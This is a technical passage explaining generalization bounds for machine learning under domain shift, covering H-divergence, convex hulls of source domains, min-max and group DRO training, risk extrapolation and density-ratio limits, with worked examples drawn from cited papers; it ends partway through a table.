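Error can still change smoothly between domains even though the loss jumps at individual points. In the earlier lab-reading example, the pooled classifier's error rose gradually with the calibration offset because few patients lay near the cutoff. In the camera example, the assumption is about the risk itself, which avoids the problem. That assumption needs separate evidence, such as tests at camera angles between those of the source domains.

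### Distances that a classifier can detect

Wasserstein distance counts every movement of the data, including movements that make no difference to the available classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance that depends on the class $H$ of classifiers. The *$H$-divergence* between two domains is

$$d_H(P,Q)=2\sup_{h\in H}\big|P[h(x)=1]-Q[h(x)=1]\big|,$$

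which lies between 0 and 2. One can estimate it from unlabelled records by training a classifier in $H$ to tell the domains apart. If the best one misplaces 10% of the source records and 20% of the new ones, the estimate is $2(1-0.1-0.2)=1.4$. If it does no better than guessing, the two shares add up to 1 and the estimate is 0. (This works when $H$ contains the reverse of each of its classifiers.)

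To bound error, they apply the same definition to a second class, $H\Delta H$, whose rules mark the inputs on which two classifiers in $H$ disagree. For cutoffs, these inputs form an interval. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $H$ with the lowest sum of errors on the two domains, and call that sum the *joint error*, $\lambda=R_P(h^*)+R_Q(h^*)$. Then for every $h$ in $H$,

$$\begin{aligned}
R_Q(h)&\le R_Q(h^*)+Q[h\ne h^*]\\
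&\le R_Q(h^*)+P[h\ne h^*]+\tfrac12d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)\\
&\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps hold because a classifier that is wrong where $h^*$ is right must disagree with it, and two classifiers that disagree on a yes-or-no label can't both be right. The middle step follows from the definition of the divergence.

In the earlier example of even and odd numbers, the bound is 1.02, of which $\lambda$ contributes 1, and nobody can measure $\lambda$ without labels from the new domain. If the new domain has exactly the same inputs as the source, and one classifier labels them all correctly in both domains, $\lambda$ is 0. Reversing every label in the new domain raises $\lambda$ to 1 without changing the source error or the divergence.

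Even the measurable part takes a lot of data. With $m$ unlabelled records from each domain and a class of VC dimension $d$, Ben-David and colleagues add a sampling term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

for a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$. For $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 records per domain, this is 0.57. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about two million records per domain. In domain generalization, both the divergence and $\lambda$ have to enter as assumptions about $U$.

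### Same inputs, different labels

Any distance that compares only inputs fails to detect a change in how those inputs are labeled. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of patients, so every distance between their input distributions is zero. One diagnoses high blood pressure above 140 and the other above 130. If 20% of patients fall between the two values, a classifier that is perfect at the first hospital has an error of 0.2 at the second.

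The bound $R_P+L\,W(P,Q)$ still holds if the distance covers labels as well as inputs. We can count a change of label as a distance of $1/L$, which is large enough because the loss ranges from 0 to 1. The distance between the hospitals is then at most $0.2/L$, so the error can rise by at most 0.2, which is the actual increase. But we can't calculate that distance without labels from the second hospital.

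Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of their bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this difference has no definite value when an input occurs in only one domain. For example, if no adult hospital has seen a child's record, nothing determines how adult hospitals would have labelled it. Any value is allowed, so the bound can be arbitrarily loose.

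They solve this by comparing labels across pairs of nearby inputs. A transport plan matches each source input $x$ with an input $x'$ from the new domain. The risk rises by at most the sum of two amounts. The first is proportional to the average distance between $x$ and $x'$, and the second to the average difference between the label distribution at $x$ in the source and at $x'$ in the new domain. Both are well defined even if the domains share no inputs. Chen and Xia add a small entropy penalty to the transport problem so that it has only one best plan, and they provide an algorithm to estimate both amounts. The algorithm needs labelled data from both domains, so it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one at a hospital that has sent no labels.

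One can also split the data by label first. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate a change in how common each class is from a change in what its members look like. Let $\pi_P(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in the source, $R_{P,c}$ the source risk on that class, and $P_c$ the distribution of its features. Their bound is

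$$R_Q\le R_P+\sum_c|\pi_Q(c)-\pi_P(c)|\,R_{P,c}+L\sum_c\pi_Q(c)\,W(P_c,Q_c).$$

For example, suppose 10% of patients at the source hospital are ill and 30% at the new one, and the classifier's risk is 0.3 on ill patients and 0.05 on healthy ones. The source risk is 0.075. The class-frequency term adds $0.2\times0.3+0.2\times0.05=0.07$, for a total of 0.145. If ill and healthy patients each look the same at both hospitals, the true risk is 0.125. The bound is higher because it takes absolute values, so it adds 0.01 for the smaller share of healthy patients instead of subtracting it. If the ill patients' features also move by 0.1, with $L=0.5$, the last term adds 0.015. Reversing all labels would also increase the last term, since it swaps the features of the two classes.

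The last term again requires labels from the new domain. Yeom and colleagues therefore replace it with an *alignment loss*, which they can reduce in training by pulling each image's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. The resulting bound also contains the diameter of the feature space, the largest distance between any two points in it. Wasserstein distance never exceeds the diameter, so this bound is no tighter than one that assumes the features have moved as far as possible.

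Alignment does seem to help as a training method, though. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, the alignment loss correlated at about 0.7 with the gap between error on the held-out collection and error on the sources. Adding the loss to pooled training raised accuracy on the worst held-out collection from 64.3% to 66.9%. The full method, which also holds out source domains during training to simulate unseen ones and blends the features of different images, reached 68.5%.

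### Rare domains that resemble common ones

If the source domains are drawn at random, they will probably include the common kinds of domain but may miss rare ones. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, assume that every rare domain resembles a common one. Under this assumption, which they call "well-represented", every possible domain lies within an $H$-divergence of $\delta$ from some domain that has probability at least $p$ under the meta-distribution. Their definition of the divergence omits the factor 2.

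Their theorem bounds the error on every possible domain, drawn or not, by

$$\frac2p\,(\hat\beta+\text{sampling error})+\delta,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the average training error over the $k$ sources. The factor $2/p$ comes from counting. A domain with probability $p$ should take about $kp$ of the $k$ places, and with high probability it takes at least half that many. If the average error over all places is $\beta$, a domain that fills $kp/2$ of them can't have an error above $2\beta/p$. With $p=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and an average error of 0.01, the bound is 0.25. An average error of 0.03 makes it 0.65, which is worse than guessing.

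One weak point of the theorem is an error in its probability bound. The paper bounds the chance that some common domain appears too few times among the sources by $e^{-k^2p^2/2}/p$, which is about $2\times10^{-21}$ for $k=100$ sources and $p=0.1$. But a domain of probability 0.1 is missing from 100 draws with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, which is far above the bound. The exponent should contain $k$ instead of $k^2$. With that correction and $p=0.1$, bringing the chance below 5% requires about 1,060 sources, or about 420 with a sharper inequality.

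The other weak point is that the divergence compares only inputs. If a rare domain had the same patients as a common one but opposite labels, the divergence between them would be zero, yet a classifier that is perfect on the common domain would misclassify every patient in the rare one. The argument works if $\delta$ instead limits how much any classifier's error can differ between the two domains.

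Deng and colleagues prove the bound for every classifier in the class, so it applies to pooled training as well as to their own method, which learns features that make it hard to tell which domain a record came from. In their experiments, that method's accuracy on an unseen domain rose from 90.6% with four sources to 95.6% with ten on synthetic data modelled on biomedical studies, and from 86.1% with three sources to 97.7% with six on coloured digits.

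### Curvature of the space of features

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, added the shape of the feature space to the analysis. They treat each domain as a point in a *Wasserstein space*, a space of probability distributions over features. They measure the distance between domains with the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which is the square root of the least average squared distance and is never smaller than $W$. All domains must share one labelling rule.

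Let $\nu$ be the average of all domains under the meta-distribution, and let $\rho_D$ be the density of domain $D$ relative to $\nu$. The constant

$$C=\sup_D\int\rho_D^2\,d\nu$$

measures how far the allowed domains depart from the average. If all domains were identical, $C$ would be 1. A domain spread evenly over a quarter of the average population has density 4 there and 0 elsewhere, which makes $C$ at least 4. (A cap on the density ratio also caps $C$.) Wang and colleagues call $1/\sqrt{C-1}$ the invariance of the features.

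The other ingredient is a number $K$, a floor on the *Ricci curvature* of the feature space. Positive curvature means, roughly, that straight paths setting out side by side draw together, as lines of longitude do on a globe. The formal condition, $CD(K,\infty)$, concerns the relative entropy $\int\rho_D\log\rho_D\,d\nu$, another measure of how far $D$ departs from $\nu$. Along a shortest path between two domains in the Wasserstein space, the entropy must sag below a straight line by an amount proportional to $K$. A known theorem then gives, for $K>0$,

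$$W_2(D,\nu)\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}\int\rho_D\log\rho_D\,d\nu}\le\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}.$$

A higher floor on curvature therefore packs the allowed domains more tightly around their average. Replacing one of $m$ source domains by another then has less effect on the average source risk, so this average varies less from one draw of sources to the next. In the bound, the term for the luck of the draw is

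$$2\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{mK}}.$$

With ten source domains, $C=1.25$ and $\delta=0.05$, the curvature term is 0.61 for $K=1$ and 0.30 for $K=4$. A standard inequality that assumes only that the risk lies between 0 and 1 gives 0.43 regardless of the curvature. The curvature term is smaller than that bound only when $K>8(C-1)$, which here means $K>2$.

The theorem bounds the average risk over domains drawn from the meta-distribution, not the worst case. But its proof also implies a worst-case bound. The proof assumes that the risks on two domains differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance between them, and the distance from the average domain $\nu$ to any allowed domain is at most $\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$. The risk on any allowed domain is therefore at most the risk on $\nu$ plus $\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$, which is 0.35 for $C=1.25$ and $K=4$.

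Curvature also depends on the units of distance. Shrinking the feature space tenfold multiplies $K$ by 100, but a classifier that makes the same predictions then has a loss ten times as steep, so the two effects cancel. More curvature helps only if the loss doesn't become correspondingly steeper.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers whose features lie on a set of spheres, and varied the radius. A smaller radius means higher curvature. They used three benchmarks, including PACS, which contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and held out one domain at a time. In most cases, the gap between the error on the held-out domain and the training error was smaller when the radius was smaller. The exception was PACS with photos held out, where the gap was small at every radius, perhaps because photos resemble one of the other styles.

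The gap between training and held-out error can shrink without the error on the new domain falling. For example, if the training error rises from 2% to 8% while the held-out error stays at 30%, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 22. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training accuracy varied with the radius, and present the gap only as supporting evidence.

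## Mixtures of the source domains

Suppose one source hospital treats only adults and another only children. A new hospital that treats both may be far from each of them, yet every one of its patients could have come from one of the two. Its domain is then a *mixture* of the sources $P_i$,

$$Q_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_iP_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the sources. If the allowed set is this hull, the worst-case risk has a simple formula that holds without assuming a smooth loss or a limit on the distance between sources.

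### The worst mixture is a single source

As with the pooled data, which are one such mixture, the risk is an average over records and so is linear in the weights:

$$R_{Q_\lambda}(f)=\sum_i\lambda_iR_{P_i}(f)\le\max_iR_{P_i}(f).$$

A mixture's risk is at most the largest source risk, and putting all the weight on the source with that risk gives equality. The worst-case risk over the convex hull of the source domains is therefore the largest source risk, which we can estimate from the training domains.

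Take two classifiers and three sources that supply equally many records:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Pooled error | Worst error on any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $g$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Pooled training picks $f$, which has a worst-case gap of 0.4, while minimizing the largest source error picks $g$. The error of $f$ on a mixture is $0.6\lambda_3$, so $f$ has a lower error than $g$ whenever the weight of source 3 is below one half. Someone who knows that this weight will never exceed 0.4 can restrict the allowed set to mixtures that satisfy this limit, on which the worst error of $f$ is 0.24.

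A mixture contains no new kinds of data point. Photographs taken at 30 degrees are not a mixture of photographs taken at 0 and 60 degrees, because every picture in the mixture shows one of those two angles. Likewise, a hospital whose lab machine reads 1 too high is not a mixture of hospitals with offsets of 0 and 2. (Sets of intermediate offsets belong to the linear models discussed later.)

The assumption fits best when the domains are groups of people whose proportions change. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) describes a model trained mostly on data from expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical people, compared with 5% on the cheaper phones that most people own.

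### Min-max training

*Federated learning* trains one model on data that stay on many phones or other devices. Mohri and colleagues propose to choose the model by

$$\min_f\max_\lambda\sum_i\lambda_i\hat R_i(f),$$

where $\hat R_i(f)$ is the average loss on the records from source $i$. Each step of their algorithm changes the model slightly to lower the weighted loss. It also raises each source's weight in proportion to the current loss there, then adjusts the weights so that they are again non-negative and add up to 1. The final model averages the parameters from all steps. If the loss is convex in these parameters, the expected distance from the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

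In the example above, the learner switches from $f$ to $g$ after one step. The weights start at 1/3 each, and the learner starts with $f$. Adding half of each source's error to its weight gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.63, and subtracting 0.1 from each makes them add up to 1 again. The third source now has a weight of 0.53, so the weighted error is 0.32 for $f$ and 0.30 for $g$. After the learner switches to $g$, the weights stop changing because $g$ has the same error on every source.

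Min-max training needs more data than pooling does. In Mohri and colleagues' bound, the main sampling term grows with $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2/n_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight on source $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of records. With pooled weights and 10,000 records in total, the square root is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$. If the weights can be anything and the smallest source has 200 records, it can reach $1/\sqrt{200}$, about seven times as much, and adding records to the other sources doesn't lower that maximum.

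Mohri and colleagues treated people with and without a doctorate as two domains in Adult, a set of census records. Pooled training classified 69.6% of the people with doctorates correctly and 82.2% of the others. Min-max training raised the first figure to 71.5% and lowered the second to 80.2%. They also trained a language model on documents and conversations and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity fell from 97 to 86 on documents but rose from 62 to 78 on conversations.

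With large neural networks, min-max training can fail to improve on pooled training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied group DRO, a version of min-max training in which the domains are known groups within one dataset. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Pooled training and group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and both classified only 41.1% of the test images in the worst group correctly. If the loss is zero on every training image, the average and the maximum over groups are both zero, so changing the group weights makes no difference.

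A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented the perfect fit. With pooling, accuracy was then 37.8% on the worst group and 95.8% on average. With group DRO, it was 86.7% on the worst group and 93.5% on average. The group DRO network's estimated error is thus at most 13.3% on any mixture of the four groups, including a collection made up mostly of blond men.

*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) assumes that the true distribution is a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights, which may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

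### When one source is merely noisy

Min-max training concentrates on the source with the highest loss even if nothing can lower that loss. Mohri and colleagues support the method with an example that also shows this drawback. The example has one input and two possible labels. In source 1 the label is always 1, and in source 2 a coin toss decides it. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true label.

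| Training goal | Predicted probability of label 1 | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest worst-case excess loss | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Pooling has a worst-case loss 0.14 higher than min-max training, and more data would not remove the difference. But min-max training gets its lower worst-case loss by predicting a probability of 0.5 for every input, which more than doubles the loss on the source with perfectly predictable labels.

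The last row shows a possible remedy, subtracting from each source's loss the lowest loss any predictor can achieve on that source. These lowest losses are 0 and 0.69, and the largest remaining loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 0.8. In practice, we would have to estimate the lowest losses, for instance by training a separate model on each source, and a source with few records gives a poor estimate.

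### Outside the hull

Suppose a share $q$ of the new hospital's patients are of a kind that no source hospital has treated, and the rest form a mixture of the sources. The error is then at most $(1-q)\max_iR_{P_i}(f)+q$. For $g$ and $q=0.1$, this bound is 0.37.

A more general bound comes from Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*. It uses a form of $H$-divergence, the distance based on what a class of classifiers can detect. Let $\bar Q=\sum_i\pi_iP_i$ be the mixture closest to the new domain $Q$, let $\gamma$ be the divergence between $Q$ and $\bar Q$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest divergence between two sources. Then

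$$R_Q(f)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{P_i}(f)+\gamma+\epsilon+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the labelling rule of the new domain and the weighted average of the sources' rules.

The proof compares $Q$ with each source and averages the results with weights $\pi_i$. By the triangle inequality, the divergence between $Q$ and source $i$ is at most $\gamma$ plus the divergence between $\bar Q$ and source $i$. This second divergence is at most $\epsilon$, because any difference in probability between two mixtures is a weighted average of differences between pairs of sources.

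If all domains share one labelling rule, then $\Delta=0$ and the bound doesn't need the term $\epsilon$. We can compare $Q$ with $\bar Q$ directly, and by linearity the risk on $\bar Q$ is exactly $\sum_i\pi_iR_{P_i}(f)$. With source risks of 0.1, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the bound that includes $\epsilon$ is 0.4, while the direct comparison gives 0.2. For a new domain inside the hull, the bound that includes $\epsilon$ is 0.3, although the risk is exactly 0.1.

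Albuquerque and colleagues nevertheless use $\epsilon$ to motivate a training method, which learns features that make the sources hard to tell apart. They tested it by classifying the moods of 15 people as positive, neutral or negative from recordings of their brain activity. When they used only source data to decide when to stop training, accuracy on people left out of training was 55.8%, compared with 52.0% for pooling. On PACS, the method's accuracy depended heavily on how they chose the stopping point. With one type of network, it averaged about 73% when they used accuracy on the held-out domain, but 66% when they used accuracy on the sources.

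Making the sources look alike can also make both divergence terms zero even when the classifier fails on a new domain. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang and colleagues describe sources in which all cats are black and all dogs are white, and a new domain with white cats and black dogs. Suppose half of the animals in every domain are cats, and the learned features record only colour. Every domain is then half black and half white, so $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero. The source error is zero too, but the classifier is wrong about every animal in the new domain, and $\Delta$ is the only term that reflects this.

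Later bounds keep the comparison with a mixture but change other terms. According to Wang and colleagues, Sicilia and colleagues (2023) measure the distance from the new domain to a set wider than the hull. This set contains every domain whose weighted average divergence from the sources is no larger than the largest divergence between two sources. The bound also includes a joint error.

Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, extend the approach to domains that differ in which classes are rare. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and an enlarged heart at another, making the hospitals' images look alike can match one disease with the other. Their bound therefore has separate terms for differences in the inputs and for differences in the label probabilities given the input. It also includes the share of cases close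 to the classifier's decision boundary, because imbalance tends to push the boundary towards the rarer class.

### Weights that may be negative

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, enlarge the hull by allowing negative weights. The weights must still add up to 1, but each may be as low as a chosen number $\lambda_{\min}$. For $m$ sources and $\lambda_{\min}\le0$, the largest weighted risk is

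$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_iR_{P_i}(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_iR_{P_i}(f).$$

It is reached by giving every source except the worst the lowest weight.

Such a combination can be a real domain. Suppose 60% of the patients at one hospital and 40% at another are over 65, and the hospitals differ in no other way. Weights of 2 and $-1$ describe a hospital where 80% of the patients are over 65. Weights of 4 and $-3$ would make that share 120%, so no such hospital exists. For the classifier $f$ with errors 0, 0 and 0.6, setting the lowest weight to $-1$ gives weights of $-1$, $-1$ and 3 and a "risk" of 1.8. No error rate can exceed 1, so this combination can't be a probability distribution. For $g$, the same formula still gives 0.3.

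Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, shows why one might accept combinations that are not real domains. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A classifier that uses only the digit's colour errs on 20% and 10% of the images in the two training domains, but on 90% in the test domain, where the relation between colour and label reverses. The best classifier based on shape errs on 25% in every domain. Pooling and min-max training over mixtures both select colour, since even its larger training-domain error is below 25%. With a lowest weight of $-1$, colour has an extrapolated risk of $2\times0.2-0.1=0.3$, so shape becomes the better choice with a risk of 0.25. The test domain is a combination of the training domains with weights of 8 and $-7$, which gives colour's test error of $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$.

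In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, accuracy in the test domain was 17.1% with pooling, 22.3% with min-max training over mixtures and 66.1% with negative weights. A variant that adds a penalty on the variance of the source risks reached 68.7%. The last two results relied on training settings tuned on the test domain. Krueger and colleagues also tested the variant on a standard set of benchmarks, using only source data to choose settings. There it was about as accurate as pooling; on PACS, for example, it scored 85.8% and pooling scored 85.7%.

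Negative weights extend the allowed set only in directions where the sources already differ. In the earlier regression example, every source had a lab offset of zero, so any weighted combination of them does too. A very negative $\lambda_{\min}$ also forces the source risks to be equal, which makes noise a problem again. Krueger and colleagues report that the method does poorly when some domains are inherently noisier than others.

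### More data from the same sources

The distance from the new domain to the hull doesn't depend on how many records each source supplies. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, tested how the error changes as the number of records grows. In most of their experiments, they trained small image networks on two source domains, varied the total number of training images, and measured error on a fixed sample from a third domain.

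| Task | Training domains | New domain | Error as training data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds or cats | Rotated by 0° and 60° | Rotated by 30° to 150° | Fell for small rotations; fell and rose again for large ones |
| Birds or cats | Blur levels 0 and 3 | Blur levels 2 to 20 | Fell for slight blur; fell and rose again for extreme blur |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated by 0° and 30° | Rotated by 15° to 60° | Fell, but more slowly and to a higher floor at larger angles |
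| Telling two kinds of object apart | Two pairs of classes | A different pair of classes | Fell slightly or stayed flat |
| Ten kinds of object | One of two image collections | The other collection | Fell steadily |
| Objects in different styles | Sketches and paintings | Cartoons | Fell steeply |

Zhang and colleagues used test samples of 400 images each for the rotated and blurred birds and cats, and averaged the error over 10 runs. The error also stayed high, falling only slightly, when they trained on drawings and sketches and tested on graphics.

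They interpret the results as a difference between domains inside and outside the hull. But even images rotated by 30° lie outside the hull of images at 0° and 60° by the literal definition, and the error on them fell. Zhang and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a domain is outside only if its divergence from every mixture exceeds $\epsilon$. The experiments therefore fit the view that distance from the mixtures matters, but they don't show a sharp change at the edge of the hull.

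Their bound adds $2\epsilon$ for domains inside the hull, and $\epsilon$ plus the distance to the hull for domains outside it. More records don't shrink these terms, which can explain why the error might stop falling. But the bound gives only an upper limit, so it can't explain why the error rises. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, meaning that the network learns patterns specific to the training rotations or blur levels.

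Pre-training the network on other images reduced the error sharply when there were few training images. But the error on birds and cats rotated by 135° still rose as the training set grew. Random cropping, flipping and padding of the training images raised the error for small training sets and lowered it for large ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten training algorithms on digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, holding out one angle at a time. Most did well on the four middle angles, which have training angles on both sides, but all ten did poorly on 0° and 75°.

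## Bounded density ratios

A mixture of the source domains gives the same weight to every record from the same source. Another assumption lets the weight differ from one data point to the next but limits how large it can get. The *density ratio*

$$\omega(z)=\frac{dQ}{d\bar P}(z)$$

is how many times more likely a data point $z=(x,y)$ is in the new domain $Q$ than in the pooled source data $\bar P$. If ill patients over 80 make up 2% of the pooled records and 10% of the records at a new hospital, their ratio is 5 on average. Over all the pooled data the ratio averages 1, and the risk on the new domain is a weighted average of the pooled losses:

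$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\omega(z)\,\ell_f(z)].$$

### A cap on the ratio

Suppose the ratio never exceeds $1/a$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1. This is the same as assuming that the new domain is a subpopulation making up at least a fraction $a$ of the pooled data, as Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, explain. For any number $\eta$,

$$R_Q(f)=\eta+\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\omega(\ell_f-\eta)]\le\eta+\frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[(\ell_f-\eta)_+],$$

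where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into 0. The equality holds because $\omega$ averages 1, and the inequality because $\omega$ lies between 0 and $1/a$. Now choose $\eta$ so that exactly a fraction $a$ of the data have a loss above it. A new domain with $\omega=1/a$ on those data and 0 elsewhere reaches the bound. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of the data, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

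For example, suppose ten records have losses of 1, 2 and 5 and seven zeros. The average loss is 0.8. With a cap of 5, the worst new domain contains only the two worst records and has a risk of 3.5. (In regression with linear shifts, one can also take the average over the worst environments instead of the worst records.)

If the loss is 0 or 1 and the pooled error is $e$, the worst case is

$$\min(1,\,e/a).$$

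An error of 5% can become 50% at a ratio of 10 and 100% at a ratio of 20. If we know both errors, the formula also gives a lower bound on the largest ratio. The tumour network from the first section had an error of 3.4% at its training hospitals and 32.7% at the fifth hospital. Some kinds of labelled image must therefore be at least 9.6 times as likely at the fifth hospital as in the training data.

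### A limit on the mean squared ratio

A cap on the ratio excludes any domain in which even one very rare kind of patient becomes common. A weaker assumption limits the mean squared ratio, $C=\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\omega^2]$. The constant in Wang and colleagues' curvature bound is the largest value of this mean over the allowed domains, using the average of all domains instead of the pooled data.

Since $\omega-1$ averages zero, we can subtract the pooled risk from the loss without changing the result:

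$$R_Q(f)-R_{\bar P}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\big[(\omega-1)(\ell_f-R_{\bar P}(f))\big]\le\sqrt{C-1}\;\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on the pooled data. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the 0–1 loss, $\sigma=\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so the error on the new domain is at most

$$e+\sqrt{(C-1)\,e(1-e)}.$$

Some allowed domain reaches this value as long as $C\le1/e$. At $C=1/e$ the bound is 1.

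| Limit | Ratio capped, $e=0.05$ | Mean square limited, $e=0.05$ | Ratio capped, $e=0.01$ | Mean square limited, $e=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

A cap on the density ratio always gives a smaller error bound than the same limit on its mean square, because a ratio of at most 10 also has a mean square of at most 10.

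Researchers usually state such limits as an *f-divergence*, $D_f(Q\|\bar P)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[f(\omega)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The Cressie–Read family has one such function for each order $k$. For $k>1$, requiring the divergence to be at most $\rho$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\omega^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho,$$

as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) shows. The case $k=2$ is the $\chi^2$-divergence, for which $C=1+2\rho$. *f-divergence robust training* is distributionally robust optimization with such a divergence in place of the Wasserstein distance.

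### When the domains don't overlap

If the new domain contains inputs that no source contains, the density ratio is infinite there and the bound guarantees nothing. If only a share $q$ of the new data consists of such inputs and the ratio for the rest is at most $1/a$, the error is at most $q+(1-q)\min(1,e/a)$, where $e$ is the pooled error. With $q=0.1$, $1/a=4$ and $e=5\%$, this limit is 28%.

The density ratio can be infinite even after a tiny change. In the earlier example of a lab machine that read 0.02 lower, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but the ratio is infinite because the two hospitals have no lab value in common. Conversely, doubling the share of children at a hospital can produce a large Wasserstein distance but needs a ratio of only 2.

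Overlap also gets thin with many features. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the pooled data, its mean shifts by $\mu$ in the new domain, and nothing else changes. The ratio $e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$ is unbounded, but its mean square is $C=e^{\mu^2}$. A shift of half a standard deviation gives $C=1.28$, and an error of 5% can then rise to at most 17%. If twelve independent features each shift by that much, $C=e^3\approx20$ and the bound is 100%.

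### Pooled training may already be the robust choice

Both worst-case formulas for the 0–1 loss depend on the classifier only through its pooled error $e$, and both rise with $e$ until they reach 1. The classifier with the lowest pooled error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and robust training cannot reduce it further.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for every f-divergence. If we replace the weights of all misclassified data points in any new domain with their average, and do the same for the correctly classified ones, the error stays the same and the divergence can't increase, because $f$ is convex. The worst domain therefore needs only two weights, and the classifier affects the worst-case error only through the number of data points it gets wrong.

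In practice, classifiers are trained on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, but this doesn't fix the method. Hu and colleagues show that, for a two-label problem, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate more robust. On all eight datasets where they trained linear classifiers, robust training had a higher average test error than pooling. The difference ranged from 0.1 points on census records (15.4% against 15.3%) to 5.6 points on satellite data (30.8% against 25.2%). Since the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error, robust training also had a higher worst-case error, which is what it is meant to minimize.

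The argument fails for losses that can take more than two values. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 1 on every record, and another has a loss of 0 on 90% of them and 8 on the remaining 10%. The second has the lower average loss, 0.8. But if the ratio can be as high as 5, its worst-case risk is 4, while the first predictor's is still 1.

It also fails if data points can't be reweighted freely in the new domain. Take the earlier classifier $f$, with errors of 0, 0 and 0.6 on three equally large sources, and $g$, with an error of 0.3 on each. Let $C=1.25$. If the weights are free, the worst-case error is 0.40 for $f$ and 0.53 for $g$, so $f$, which pooling chooses, is better. If all data points from the same source must have the same weight, the worst-case error is 0.34 for $f$ and 0.30 for $g$, so $g$ is better.

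Hu and colleagues propose this second kind of restriction, with groups that the user chooses. On the census records, they grouped people by class label and allowed only the class frequencies to change. Training for this case lowered the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

### When only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, the density ratio depends only on the input $x$. If $r(x)$ is the probability that a classifier is wrong about a patient with record $x$, the risk on the new domain is $\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\omega(x)\,r(x)]$. When the ratio is capped at $1/a$, the worst-case error is therefore the average of $r(x)$ over the fraction $a$ of inputs where $r(x)$ is highest. If a classifier errs on 5% of patients because 5% of diagnoses are random mistakes, spread evenly over all records, its error stays at 5% however large the ratio is.

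Pooling the data can then lead us to choose the less robust classifier. Suppose common cases make up 80% of the pooled data and unusual cases 20%, and the density ratio is at most 4.

| | Error on common cases | Error on unusual cases | Pooled error | Worst case, only inputs change | Worst case, labels may change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
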